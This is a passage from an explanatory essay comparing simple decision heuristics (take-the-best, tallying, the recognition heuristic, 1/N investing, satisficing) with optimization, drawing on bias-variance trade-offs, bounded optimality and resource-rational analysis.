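In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared these methods on 20 real data sets from psychology, biology, economics and other fields. One task was to judge which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate, from cues such as writing scores. The researchers fitted each method to half of the data and tested it on the other half. These are the averages:

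| Method | Cues looked up | Correct on the data used for fitting | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression fit the old data best but predicted the new data worst. The margins were small, but when Gigerenzer and his colleagues asked audiences to guess the result, experienced decision theorists consistently said that take-the-best would do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

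In 2003, Nick Chater and colleagues then compared take-the-best with stronger competitors on the task of judging which of two cities is larger. The competitors were a neural network, a decision-tree method and two methods that rely on similar past cases. Take-the-best matched or beat them all when the training data covered up to 40% of the cities, but fell behind when it covered more. However, the test cities included the ones used for training, which favors methods that memorize. When Brighton repeated the comparison and tested only on new cities, take-the-best performed best at every sample size.

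Heuristics do less well in the largest comparisons. Şimşek and Buckmann (2015) used 63 data sets to study how fast people could learn simple heuristics from experience, and found that a few examples were enough for substantial progress. Tallying was the most reliable heuristic when examples were scarce. In another test, on 56 data sets, they compared heuristics with powerful learning methods such as random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The heuristics were on average a few percentage points behind the best of these methods.

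More recent methods have also struggled with small data sets. Knauer, Grimm and Rodner (2024), in *PMLBmini*, tested automated machine learning and deep neural networks on 44 data sets of at most 500 cases each. These methods often failed to do noticeably better than logistic regression, which is much simpler. This suggests that complex methods offer little advantage when data are scarce, but it doesn't show that take-the-best would do as well, because logistic regression still estimates a weight for every cue.

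### Bias and variance

Gigerenzer and Brighton explain these results by splitting a method's average squared error into three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise.

If the same method is given many different samples of the same size, its bias is the difference between its average prediction and the truth, and its variance measures how much its predictions change from sample to sample. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method could predict.

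Suppose you want to estimate a quantity whose true value is 10, and each measurement has a random error with a variance of 9. If you average n measurements, your estimate has no bias and a variance of 9/n. Or you could ignore the measurements and always answer 11, which has a bias of 1 and no variance, so its squared error is always 1. With three measurements, averaging has an expected squared error of 3, so the fixed answer is better. With nine, the two are equal, and with 90, the expected squared error of averaging falls to 0.1.

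The fixed answer helps only because it's close to the truth. If you always answered 15, your squared error would be 25, and even a single measurement would do better. The same is true of heuristics, which is why their defenders emphasize the environment so much.

Gigerenzer and Brighton demonstrate the effect with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves to random samples of 30 days and then predicted the other days. More flexible curves always fitted the 30 days better. But a fairly simple curve, a polynomial of degree 4, predicted the other days best. More flexible curves did worse because they also fitted random variation in the sample. In an artificial version where the true curve had degree 3, a curve of degree 2 predicted better than one of degree 10, even though only the degree-10 curve could have matched the true curve exactly.

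Take-the-best keeps variance low by ignoring overlap between cues. A more thorough version would rank each remaining cue only on the cases that earlier cues leave undecided. This version fits old data better, but on the city task it predicted new cities less accurately. In the football example, the last result favors one side in all five matches, so no undecided matches would remain for ranking the other two cues. Even the simple validities are unreliable with so little data. In the table, teams with more recent goals tend to lose, which is almost certainly an accident.

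Ignoring overlap between cues can make predictions worse. Gigerenzer and Brighton built an artificial environment with unrelated cues, where take-the-best has no bias. The more thorough version still predicted better because it had less variance there.

### When recognizing more cities makes you less accurate

A different less-is-more effect comes from the recognition heuristic, also proposed by Goldstein and Gigerenzer. If you have heard of only one of two cities, you assume it's larger. If you recognize both, you use whatever else you know, and if you recognize neither, you guess.

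Suppose there are N cities, you recognize n of them, and someone asks you about every possible pair. Let α be the chance of being right when you recognize exactly one, and β the chance when you recognize both. Then

accuracy = [2n(N − n)α + n(n − 1)β + ½(N − n)(N − n − 1)] / [N(N − 1)].

The three terms in the numerator cover pairs where you recognize one city, both cities and neither. With 100 cities, α = 0.8 and β = 0.6, the results are:

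| Cities recognized | 0 | 20 | 50 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 60% | 68% | 68% | 66% | 60% |

Someone who recognizes half of the cities does better than someone who recognizes all of them, and recognizing 20 is as good as recognizing 100. The effect occurs whenever α is greater than β, provided that neither changes as you learn about more cities.

When Goldstein and Gigerenzer quizzed German and American students, each group did better on the other country's cities. Later experiments had mixed results, possibly because the effect is usually small. The heuristic also works well outside geography. Picking the player whose name people recognized predicted Wimbledon matches in 2003 and 2005 at least as well as the official rankings.

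But the person who recognizes every city does worse because they have lost a useful cue, not because of the facts they've learned. They can no longer separate famous cities from obscure ones by asking which they've heard of. If they had kept a list of the first 50 cities they knew, they could use it for the 2,500 pairs with exactly one city on the list, and use their other knowledge for the remaining 2,450. If that knowledge is right for 60% of the remaining pairs, their overall accuracy is 70%, which beats everyone in the table. So this effect depends on how human memory works, and an agent that kept better records could avoid it.

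### Dividing money equally

Equal division, or 1/N, is a decision rule under which an investor puts the same amount into each of N assets, whatever anyone forecasts. Its main rival is the mean-variance method of Harry Markowitz, who won a Nobel prize in economics for this work. An investor using that method estimates each asset's average return and how the returns vary together, then computes the portfolio with the best balance of return and risk. Gigerenzer and Brighton point out that Markowitz used 1/N for his own retirement savings.

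DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, compared equal division with 14 other models on seven sets of monthly returns. They used the previous 120 months to choose a portfolio for the next month, then moved forward a month and repeated the process. One of their measures was the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a risk-free asset, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. Here are three of the data sets:

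| Data set | Equal division | Mean-variance, estimated from past data | Mean-variance, with hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| US stock sectors | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| International indexes | 0.13 | −0.07 | 0.21 |
| US stocks grouped by size and value, with four market factors | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.54 |

None of the 14 models was consistently better than equal division, though a few did better on particular data sets. The last column gives the results for an investor who knew the average returns and how they were related over the whole period. This investor did far better than equal division, which cannot use that knowledge. But investors with only ten years of data usually did worse than equal division.

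The mean-variance method does so badly because small errors in estimated returns can lead it to recommend extreme investments. DeMiguel and colleagues imagine two nearly identical assets that each return 8% a year on average. The best portfolio splits the investor's wealth equally between them. If the investor mistakenly estimates a 9% return for the first asset, the method recommends putting 635% of their wealth into it, funded by short selling the second asset, which means selling borrowed shares worth 535% of their wealth.

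The result has held up fairly well. Gelmini and Uberti (2024) repeated the study in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, using returns up to 2023. More strategies beat equal division than before, but none did so significantly on every data set. The plain mean-variance method had a Sharpe ratio of 0.42 on one data set, where equal division had 0.19, but only 0.06 on another, where equal division had 0.22. Li found that optimizing rules significantly outperformed equal division in no more than 10% of data sets.

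### How much data does optimization need?

DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated when optimization should start to win. In the simplest case, the investor knows how the returns vary together and only has to estimate their averages. Let S be the monthly Sharpe ratio of the best possible portfolio and E that of equal division. Then the mean-variance method needs more than

N / (S² − E²)

months of data. For values typical of the US stock market, S = 0.15 and E = 0.12, this gives about 3,100 months for 25 assets and 6,200 months for 50. Having to estimate how the returns vary together raises the requirement somewhat.

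The number of months required depends heavily on how much better the best portfolio is than equal division. With S = 0.4 and E = 0.2, the formula gives only 208 months, or about 17 years, for 25 assets. Adding assets raises N, but it can also widen the gap between the best portfolio and equal division. Researchers studying Chinese stocks found that optimization had a clear advantage when there were many assets, but trading fees removed nearly all of the profit unless the investor also avoided short selling.

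The advantage of take-the-best also depends on scarce data. Parpart and colleagues reused one of the original 20 data sets, where the task is to judge which of two houses sold for more. Take-the-best predicted better than regression when both learned from 20 comparisons, but worse when both learned from 100.

### The settings in between

Parpart and colleagues go further and argue that ignoring information is hardly ever the best policy, even when data are scarce. Their main idea is easy to see in the measurement example, where the choice was between averaging the measurements and always answering 11. You could also take a weighted average of the two. The table shows the expected squared error of each, using the best possible weights for the blend:

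| Measurements | Always answer 11 | Average the measurements | Best blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 90 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

The blend is better than both alternatives at every sample size. It uses all the data but gives them less weight when the sample is small.

Parpart and colleagues prove that tallying and take-the-best are extreme cases of such a blend. For tallying, they start from ridge regression, which chooses the cue weights that minimize

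squared error on the sample + θ × (sum of the squared weights).

In Bayesian terms, θ is the strength of a prior belief that the weights are close to zero. At θ = 0, the prior has no effect and the method is ordinary regression. As θ increases, all the weights shrink. If you know in advance which way each cue points, the weights also become more equal relative to one another. In the limit their relative sizes are the same, and since only relative sizes affect the prediction, the method becomes tallying. The researchers obtain take-the-best in a similar way, with a prior that suppresses the adjustments for overlap between cues.

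They then tested the whole range of settings on Czerlinski's 20 data sets, with 10, 20 and 115 training comparisons. On the smaller samples, take-the-best beat ordinary regression on 18 of the data sets and tallying beat it on 11. But an intermediate setting did best on all 20. Regression did better than tallying when it was given the direction of each cue, so tallying's earlier success may have come partly from regression getting directions wrong, as happens with recent goals in the football table.

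However, someone has to choose the setting. In the measurement example, choosing the best blend requires knowing how far 11 is from the truth, and if you knew that, you would know the answer. Parpart and colleagues tried many settings and reported which did best, but a person facing a new kind of problem would have to guess or use some of the data to find out. Take-the-best has no such setting. Still, the best setting for each data set stayed roughly the same as the sample grew, so someone with a little experience of similar problems might choose well.

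A heuristic's bias can limit its accuracy, but it doesn't always lead to wrong choices. Parpart and colleagues write that "no amount of data can overcome the heuristics' inductive biases", and in the measurement example the error of the fixed answer never falls below 1. But suppose the true weights of four cues are 8, 4, 2 and 1. Each weight is greater than all the later ones combined, so the first cue that favors one side always decides the choice. If take-the-best looks up the cues in this order, it makes the same choices as a weighted sum with perfectly known weights. Structures that help simple rules in this way were common in a collection of 51 natural data sets.

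### When the world keeps changing

Defenders of heuristics reply that data often stay scarce however long anyone collects them. Gigerenzer has said in a popular account that the mean-variance method would need about five hundred years of stock data to beat 1/N with fifty funds. He adds that this assumes the same stocks, and the stock market, will still be around. Collins, who quotes the passage in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, warns that the research behind the story is messier. Gelmini and Uberti similarly argue that old data may be of little use for judging current market conditions.

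Gigerenzer and Brighton argue by considering how they would design a mind for different worlds. In a perfectly predictable world, perfect memory would be enough. In an uncertain but stable world, a very flexible mind would do well once it had enough observations. For a world that changes in unforeseen ways, they would build a mind that judges quickly from a few observations, using several biased tools suited to different tasks.

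A more intelligent investor can't avoid this problem just by measuring more often. A stock's average growth rate over ten years depends only on its price at the start and at the end, so you learn no more about it from hourly prices than from yearly ones. DeMiguel and colleagues found that errors in estimating average returns do much more damage than errors in estimating how returns vary together.

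However, this reply works better against ordinary regression than against Parpart's intermediate settings. Suppose the quantity in the measurement example keeps changing, so that only the latest three measurements are ever relevant. As long as the fixed answer stays equally close to the truth, it always beats the average, with an error of 1 against 3. But the best blend of the two still has an error of only 0.75.

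An agent can also use knowledge from elsewhere. TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions from small tables of data, learns from millions of artificial data sets before it sees a real one, which in effect gives it a prior. If such a prior fits the real problem well, a predictor can make good use of a few observations without ignoring any of them.

### Putting intelligence into the choice of rule

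If different heuristics suit different environments, people have to choose between them, and intelligence may help most with that choice. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe three things that guide it. One is memory, since you can't use the recognition heuristic to compare two cities if you've heard of both. Another is feedback, because people tend to repeat strategies that have worked. The third is the structure of the environment. Recognizing the name of a Swiss city is a good guide to its population (right 86% of the time) but not to its distance from the center of Switzerland (51%). In an experiment by Rüdiger Pohl, people's judgments agreed with the recognition heuristic 89% of the time for population and 54% of the time for distance.

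The psychologist Arndt Bröder used a simulated stock market game to study whether more intelligent people choose better. Players tended to use take-the-best more when it earned more than weighing all the cues. When it did, the players who used it had higher intelligence scores on average. If heuristics were only a way of coping with limited ability, we would expect the reverse. The finding is a correlation, so it doesn't show what the more intelligent players did differently. They may have been quicker to notice which strategy was earning more.

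An agent that chooses well among heuristics can do better than one that always uses the same heuristic. On the house-price task, it could use take-the-best after 20 comparisons and switch to regression after 100. If its method of choosing stays fixed, predicting more accurately which heuristic will work improves its results until it always picks the best one available for each problem. After that, it can improve only by gaining a new heuristic or using an existing one better. Choosing also takes time and effort, which may sometimes outweigh the improvement.

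## The case that heuristics are the best use of limited computing

Heuristics can also be worth using even with unlimited data, because computing takes time. An agent has to decide before it's too late to act, so a quick rule may leave it better off than a careful calculation.

On this view, heuristics are compatible with maximizing. Maximizing is the standard for judging an agent's program, and the program that scores highest on a limited machine is often a heuristic.

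### Choosing a program instead of an action

I. J. Good, who proved the theorem about free information, also considered agents whose thinking uses time and other resources. In 1971 he defined "type II" rationality as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". A type II chess player with one minute left for a move would examine the lines of play that lead to the best move it can find in that minute.

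But the player first has to work out which lines those are. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian point out that this problem is often harder than the original one, and solving it uses up the same minute. They therefore look for the best program for the machine to run over all its moves, instead of the best calculation for each move.

Suppose a machine M can run any program in a set L, and will face situations drawn from a set E. Let V(l, M, E) be the average utility of what happens when M runs program l. The bounded-optimal program is the one with the highest average:

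l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all l in L.

The same formula describes a perfectly rational agent if the choice is among all possible ways of responding to what the agent observes, including ones that no program could carry out in time, rather than only among programs. A chess program that searched every game to its end would find perfect moves, but it would lose on time. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any of 2^(2²⁶) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Few of them play legal chess, but at least one must have the best average score against a given set of opponents under tournament rules. The definition doesn't require that program to calculate expected utilities.

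Russell and Subramanian find the bounded-optimal program for some simple machines. One is a simulated mail sorter that reads zip codes with neural networks. Slower networks read more accurately, but the next letter may arrive at any moment, and a letter still unread by then goes to the reject bin. The best program runs a fast network first and then slower ones as time allows. At about six letters a minute, it does roughly 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. The designer has to compare expected utilities to find this sequence, but the sorter only runs it and uses the best answer it has so far.

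### The value of a computation

We can also ask whether a particular piece of thinking is worthwhile. The value of a computation is

expected value of the option you'd choose afterwards − expected value of the option you'd choose now − cost of the time.

Suppose you think option A is worth 5 and option B is worth 4. An hour of calculation would show B's true value, which is equally likely to be 2 or 6. If it's 6, you switch and gain 1, so the calculation improves your choice by 0.5 on average. If an hour of your time is worth 0.2, the net value of the calculation is 0.3. But if the calculation could only move your estimate of B up or down by 0.5, you would take A whatever you found, and you'd lose 0.2.

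This is the same reasoning as in Good's theorem, but with a deduction for obtaining the information. It suggests that an agent should stop thinking when no further computation has a positive value, but an agent that considers computations one at a time can stop too early. Suppose two separate calculations could each move B up or down by 0.75, with 0.05 deducted for each. Neither can lift B above A by itself, but together they have a one-in-four chance of lifting it to 5.5. That chance is worth 0.125 on average, which is more than the 0.1 deducted for doing both.

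*Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) gives an example with an urn of balls numbered from 1 to 10, in which high numbers are rare. You draw as often as you like, replacing the ball each time, and your score is the highest number you've seen minus a deduction for each draw. If the deduction is 0.02, it's best to stop after about 35 draws, when the highest number averages 9.3. If the deduction were a tenth as large, it would be best to make about 120 draws, and the average would rise to 9.9. If you still stopped at 35, you would lose less to deductions than before, but your highest number would still average 9.3.

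### Deriving people's heuristics

The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply bounded optimality to people. In *Resource-rational analysis* (2020), they define the best heuristic for a given brain and situation as the one with the highest

expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and mental resources it uses,

among all the heuristics that the brain can carry out. The cost arises because people can't spend the same time and attention on their other decisions.

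To apply this, a researcher describes the problem that people face, lists the mental operations available to them and how much time and effort each one takes, and derives the algorithm that best balances good results against that time and effort. The researcher then compares the algorithm with what people do and may revise the assumptions. Revisions need care, because a researcher who could set the time and effort figures after seeing the behavior could make almost any behavior look optimal. Lieder and Griffiths allow an analysis to conclude that people fall well short of the optimum, once the researcher has made a reasonable attempt to model their limits.

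Researchers have tested the approach with a task called Mouselab. Participants choose among gambles with hidden payoffs, which they uncover with the mouse, so the experimenters can see which payoffs each person looked at and in what order.

A small version shows how the best strategy depends on the situation. Someone will draw a ball that is either red or blue. For each color, each of two gambles pays either a prize or nothing, with equal probability. You can uncover one payoff at a time for 5 cents. This is how much you can expect to gain, before paying the 5 cents, from uncovering what the first gamble pays on red:

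| | Red has a 90% chance | Red has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Prize of $1 | 22.5 cents | 12.5 cents |
| Prize of 25 cents | 5.6 cents | 3.1 cents |

With a small prize and even odds, looking at a payoff isn't worth 5 cents, so the best strategy is to choose at random. When red is very likely, the best strategy is to check only the payoffs for red, which is a form of take-the-best. If looking cost almost nothing, the best strategy would be to uncover every payoff that could affect the choice and compare the average payoffs, as an expected-utility maximizer would.

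*Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* reports a much larger test, with more than 2,300 participants. The researchers systematically varied the task and used a computer to derive the best strategy for each version. They gave the computer no known heuristics, but it derived take-the-best for some versions and weighing all the payoffs by their probabilities for others. In an earlier experiment, it had also found a heuristic new to the researchers that combines take-the-best with satisficing, and people turned out to use it.

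*Identifying Resource-Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice*, the journal version of this work, concludes that people adapt their strategies to the situation and generally make good use of their limited resources, but don't always take full advantage of how a task is set up. So people adjust how they decide, at least roughly, when the benefits of thinking change.

### Deciding from one sample

An agent often can't look up a probability, but it can imagine how things might turn out, with more likely outcomes coming to mind more often. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) studies an agent that imagines a few such outcomes, called samples, and picks the action that does best in most of them.

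Suppose you're driving to the airport and can take a bridge or a tunnel. If you thought through everything you know about the traffic, you'd be 70% confident that the bridge is faster. Instead, you imagine the traffic once and take whichever route is faster in your imagination. You then choose the bridge 70% of the time, and you're right 58% of the time. The people in Simon's guessing experiment got the same score, as they would if they drew one sample before each guess. With more samples, if q is the probability that most of them favor the bridge, you're right with probability 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q):

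| Samples | 1 | 3 | 5 | 11 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You choose the bridge | 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% | 100% |
| You're right | 58% | 61% | 63% | 67% | 70% |

Whether one sample is enough depends on how long sampling takes. Suppose you earn $1 for each right answer, lose nothing for a wrong one, and take a second to give each answer. In 100 seconds, you can make 100 random guesses and earn $50 on average. If you spend another second on a sample for each question, you can answer only 50 questions and earn at most $50.

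If wrong answers lose as much as right ones earn, at least one sample is always worthwhile. Vul and colleagues average over all levels of confidence and find that one sample is best as long as acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling. Working through their model, we find that the best number of samples depends on R, the time it takes to act divided by the time it takes to draw a sample. One sample is best when R is below 9, three when it's between 9 and 25, and five when it's between 25 and 49. The best number is therefore roughly √R, so if samples become a hundred times faster to draw, the agent should draw about ten times as many.

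There is some evidence that people decide from very few samples. In one experiment, people predicted the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answer was close to the best possible prediction, but individual answers varied much as real baking times do, as if each person had thought of only one or a few cakes.

People don't always choose the best amount of thinking, though. Lieder and Griffiths describe experiments in which people judge which way most of the dots on a screen are moving and try to earn as many points per second as they can. Participants tend to collect too much evidence before answering.

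### From habit to maximizing

In the urn and airport examples, the agent decides how many samples to draw. Ortega and Braun describe the effect of limited computing more generally. Their agent starts with a default probability p₀(x) of taking each action x, and we can think of these probabilities as its habits. The further thinking moves the agent from these habits, the more it has to compute.

To measure this cost, they assume that it depends only on how probable an outcome was beforehand, that less probable outcomes cost more, and that the costs of successive steps add up. These assumptions leave only one possibility. Settling on an outcome that had probability p costs −(1/β) log p, where a higher β means cheaper computing. The agent then picks the probabilities p(x) that maximize its average utility minus the average cost of leaving its habits:

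Σ p(x)U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log[p(x)/p₀(x)].

The solution is

p(x) ∝ p₀(x) × exp(βU(x)),

where ∝ means that we rescale the results so they add up to 1.

For example, suppose a commuter drives 80% of the time, takes the train 15% of the time and cycles 5% of the time, out of habit. Driving is worth 1, the train 2 and cycling 3. As β rises, the commuter's choices change like this:

| | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 5 | No limit |
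|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives | 80% | 51% | 17% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Takes the train | 15% | 26% | 24% | 2% | 0% |
| Cycles | 5% | 23% | 59% | 98% | 100% |
| Average utility | 1.25 | 1.73 | 2.42 | 2.98 | 3 |

At β = 0 the commuter acts purely from habit, and as β grows without limit the commuter gradually approaches a maximizer. A quantilizer also stays close to a default distribution, but its designers keep it there for safety rather than because computing is scarce.

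More computing can't lead an agent to choose an option it would never consider. If the default probability of cycling were exactly 0, the formula would keep it at 0 for every β, and the commuter's average utility could never exceed 2.

### When computing gets cheaper

A fixed heuristic can have a ceiling even when an agent that revises its heuristics keeps improving. Russell and Subramanian use an example with three decision procedures. One takes 2 seconds and gives a result worth 0.2, one takes 5 seconds and gives 0.5, and one takes 7 seconds and gives 0.7. With a known deadline, they prove that the bounded-optimal program is simply the best procedure that finishes in time. If the deadline is 4 seconds, this is what happens as the machine gets faster:

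| Speed of the machine | Keeps the fastest procedure | Switches to the best that finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1.25 times | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 1.75 times | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 10 times | 0.2 | 0.7 |

On the original machine, the two agents behave identically, and both are bounded-optimal. On a faster machine, the first gains nothing, while the second improves until it runs out of better procedures. After that, it can improve only if someone else or the agent itself invents a new one.

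Russell and Subramanian speculate that good designs will stay good over a fairly wide range of machine speeds, so an agent may not have to redesign itself whenever its hardware improves. They expect two exceptions. On very small machines, a slight change in speed can change which program is best. On machines powerful enough to compute the ideal decision outright, the best program could maximize. So heuristics that are the best use of limited computing may not be the best once computing is plentiful.

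### Is this maximizing one level up?

A skeptic could reply that if a designer has searched for the program with the highest expected utility, the designer has maximized even though the agent doesn't, so this argument doesn't defend non-maximizing.

In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that maximizing is the right standard for judging both actions and ways of deciding, but that a way of deciding can meet this standard without itself maximizing. Calculating the expected utility of every option takes time and often isn't the best thing to do.

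Thorstad gives the example of someone booking a hotel room for a conference. They decide to take the first room that costs less than $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars and offers breakfast. They turn down an excellent $100 room because it's six miles away, and end up with a barely acceptable one near the top of their price range. By Simon's procedural standard, this was still a rational booking, because the person decided in a sensible way. Thorstad thinks we should judge the way of deciding and the booking separately. The person booked the wrong room, even though satisficing may have been the best way to decide, since comparing every hotel would have taken all evening.

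Lieder and Griffiths add that no designer has to do the maximizing either. They contrast their theory with a 1961 model by the economist George Stigler, in which shoppers work out how long to spend comparing prices. In their own theory, people hardly ever solve such a problem, because evolution and learning have already given them good heuristics, mostly by keeping what worked.

These replies show that an agent can decide well without maximizing at the moment of choice. But for the agent to improve, something has to compare programs by their results and replace the worse ones, whether that is a designer, evolution, or a part of the agent itself. Otherwise, the agent's current heuristic limits how well it can decide.

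### Choosing how to choose

If an agent has to choose its way of deciding, it seems to need a way of making that choice too. Thorstad uses saving for retirement as an example. You have to choose an amount to save, but you could also choose how to work out the amount, for example with a rule of thumb or a spreadsheet. Then you could think about how to choose between those two, and so on without end.

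Some theorists have looked for a solution by following this series to infinity. The economist Philippe Mongin found that one version of the series has a solution only if the agent's way of deciding leads to the same action whatever the world is like, and so ignores all evidence. The philosopher Jon Elster suggested that you should stop at some level and satisfice. Thorstad replies that satisficing doesn't end the series, because you still have to set a target, decide where to search first, and know when to lower your standards.

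In his own view, each level is a separate problem with its own answer, and you can solve one without solving them all. People face a problem only at the levels where they have a real choice, probably just the first few. Beyond those, the best thing to do may be nothing, because thinking at, say, the twelfth level would be too slow and unreliable to be worthwhile.

Deciding whether to keep thinking can also be very simple. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, although the right answer is 5. Yet in experiments, people take longer and feel less sure of their answers on such problems than on similar ones without a tempting wrong answer. This doubt can prompt them to check, without any reasoning about how to reason. People who rely on doubt will sometimes miss a wrong answer, but checking every easy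 answer would take far too long.

Ortega and Braun avoid the regress in a different way. Their agent searches at random until its resources run out, then takes the best option it has found. It never reasons about its limits or decides how much to think, but it still benefits from more resources because they let it search for longer.

The sampling example suggests that mistakes at the higher levels needn't matter much either. If acting takes 100 times as long as drawing a sample, nine samples are best. An agent that draws three earns 7% less, and one that draws 31 earns 11% less. A rough guess about how hard to think captures most of the benefit, so thinking carefully about that guess would add little.

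### When nobody can find the best program

The bounded-optimal program exists by definition, but the definition doesn't show how to find it. Russell and Subramanian say they can't yet identify the best chess program for an 8-megabyte computer, and they concede that strict bounded optimality is probably out of reach for anything much more complicated than their examples.

"Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents" proposes a weaker standard than bounded optimality, called asymptotic bounded optimality. Roughly, a program meets it if, for some fixed k, the program running on a machine k times as fast would do at least as well on hard enough problems as any other program on the original machine. The standard is useful only if k is fairly small.

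For example, suppose you have the best program for each known deadline but don't know when the actual deadline will be. You can run the programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, in that order, and use the best answer so far when time runs out. On a machine four times as fast, this always does at least as well as the program designed for the actual deadline. If time runs out after 5 seconds, the faster machine has done work that would take the original machine 20 seconds. The first four programs need only 15 of those seconds, so the 8-second program has finished, and it is at least as good as the best 5-second one.

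Russell and Subramanian also prove that an agent can get close to the bounded-optimal program by learning. If each procedure it learns is within 0.01 of the best one with the same running time, and its estimates of their quality are off by at most 0.01, the program it builds from them is at most 0.03 worse than the bounded-optimal one. For some kinds of procedure, an agent can reach this accuracy with high probability from a manageable number of examples. But the proof assumes that future problems resemble past ones, and an agent's own learning may change the problems it faces.

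Lieder and Griffiths also concede that people may need "heuristics for choosing heuristics", and they think it's too early to know how close people come to the best use of their resources. So the theory gives good reason to expect that revising heuristics will improve an agent's results, but it doesn't show that any real agent has the best program for its hardware.

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) extends this approach to a standard other than expected utility. That standard is contractualism, the view that the right principles are those that people with different values would agree on through fair deliberation. An AI system can't work out the result of such deliberation every time it acts, so the paper recommends approximations, chosen to suit the situation, that give up some accuracy to save resources. For instance, an AI assistant might follow a standing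 rule about confidential documents in routine cases and consider what everyone affected would accept only when the stakes are high.

If this works, cheaper computing would let AI systems come closer to the ideal agreement, just as it lets the commuter come closer to maximizing. But it will be harder to tell which approximations are good. The designer of a mail sorter can count misread letters, but nobody can directly check what a fair deliberation among millions of people would have concluded.

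## Satisficing: what an agent with a target gains from better prediction

A satisficer with better forecasts may find an acceptable option sooner or miss its target less often, but it has no reason to look for anything better. How much it can gain depends largely on how high the target is and whether it changes.

### Simon's two models

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon argued that there was no evidence that people making complicated decisions carry out the calculations that expected utility requires. He suggested some simpler procedures for an agent with limited knowledge and computing ability. In one of them, every outcome is either satisfactory or unsatisfactory, and the agent takes two steps:

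1. Find a set of outcomes that are all satisfactory.
2. Look for an option whose possible outcomes all belong to that set.

If the agent examines options one at a time, it takes the first that meets its target. Simon thought this was one reason chess players consider so few of the legal lines of play, which number about 10²⁴ when looking eight moves ahead for each player.

He claimed that satisficing makes sense for an agent with limited abilities, not that people always decide this way or that a satisficer does as well as a maximizer with unlimited abilities. He treated the effect of raising the agent's limits as a separate question.

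His 1956 model gives a partial answer. An animal needs only food, which it finds at a fraction p of the points in its environment. From each point, d paths lead onward. The animal can see v moves ahead and starves after H moves without a meal. Each move brings dᵛ new points into view, and the animal must spot food within H − v moves to reach it in time, so

chance of finding food in time = 1 − (1 − p)^((H − v) × dᵛ).

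Simon also turned the idea into a short story about Hugo, who lives in a castle where a few of the rooms contain food. The doors are made of glass, so he can see five or six rooms ahead. Suppose that four doors lead onward from each room, one room in 1,000 has food, and Hugo can make 20 moves between meals:

| Rooms ahead Hugo can see | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding a meal in time | 7% | 25% | 66% | 98% | Over 99.99% |

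Seeing further greatly improves Hugo's chances of survival up to about four rooms, but hardly affects them beyond that. He could use even better sight to find the nearest or tastiest meal, but in this model he doesn't care about that.

### What a fixed target leaves on the table

Suppose you have to get to work within 40 minutes, and you check the bus, the train and the car in that order:

| | Rough forecast | Precise forecast |
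|---|---|---|
| Bus | 30–55 minutes | 45–50 minutes |
| Train | 25–50 minutes | 30–35 minutes |
| Car | 20–60 minutes | 20–25 minutes |

With the rough forecasts, no option is certain to be fast enough, so Simon's procedure doesn't give you an answer. With the precise ones, you reject the bus and take the train. You're sure to arrive on time and don't have to look up the car, though it would have been about ten minutes faster.

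Once the satisficer can immediately find an option that it knows with certainty is acceptable, better forecasts no longer help it. It often does better than its target, but only because the first acceptable option it finds happens to be a good one. That is why, in the earlier example with normally distributed values, the satisficer gained nothing from a longer list.

This assumes that the forecasts don't affect the order of the search. If you check the most promising option first, the first one that passes also has the best forecast, and you choose exactly as a maximizer would. Simon's procedure doesn't specify the order, and he remarked that there was no theory to predict it.

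### A maximizer with a cap

Simon anticipated the objection that a house seller who is satisfied with any price above $15,000 would still prefer $25,000 to $16,000. One of his replies was that classifying outcomes only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory can reasonably approximate a utility function that rises and then flattens out.

If outcomes are certain, a satisficer may behave like a maximizer whose utility stops rising at the target. Such a maximizer is indifferent between all the options that reach the target, so it may as well take the first one it finds.

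A satisficer and a maximizer with a capped payoff can choose differently when there is risk. Suppose three options each pay either $100 or nothing, with a 96%, 99% and 99.9% chance of paying $100. A satisficer that requires a 95% chance of $100 takes the first. A maximizer with a cap at $100 values them at 96, 99 and 99.9, so it takes the third, and it would prefer a fourth option with a 99.99% chance. By Good's theorem, the maximizer never expects to lose from free information, and it can keep gaining from better forecasts until it is certain to reach the cap.

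Neither agent can average more than $100 here. The maximizer is limited because its goal has a maximum, whereas the satisficer can stop at 96% even if reaching $100 is all that matters.

### Targets that move

Simon expected that an agent's target, or aspiration level, would tend to rise when the agent finds satisfactory options easily and fall when it has trouble finding them. He added that a persistent agent might respond to failure by looking for new options before lowering its target.

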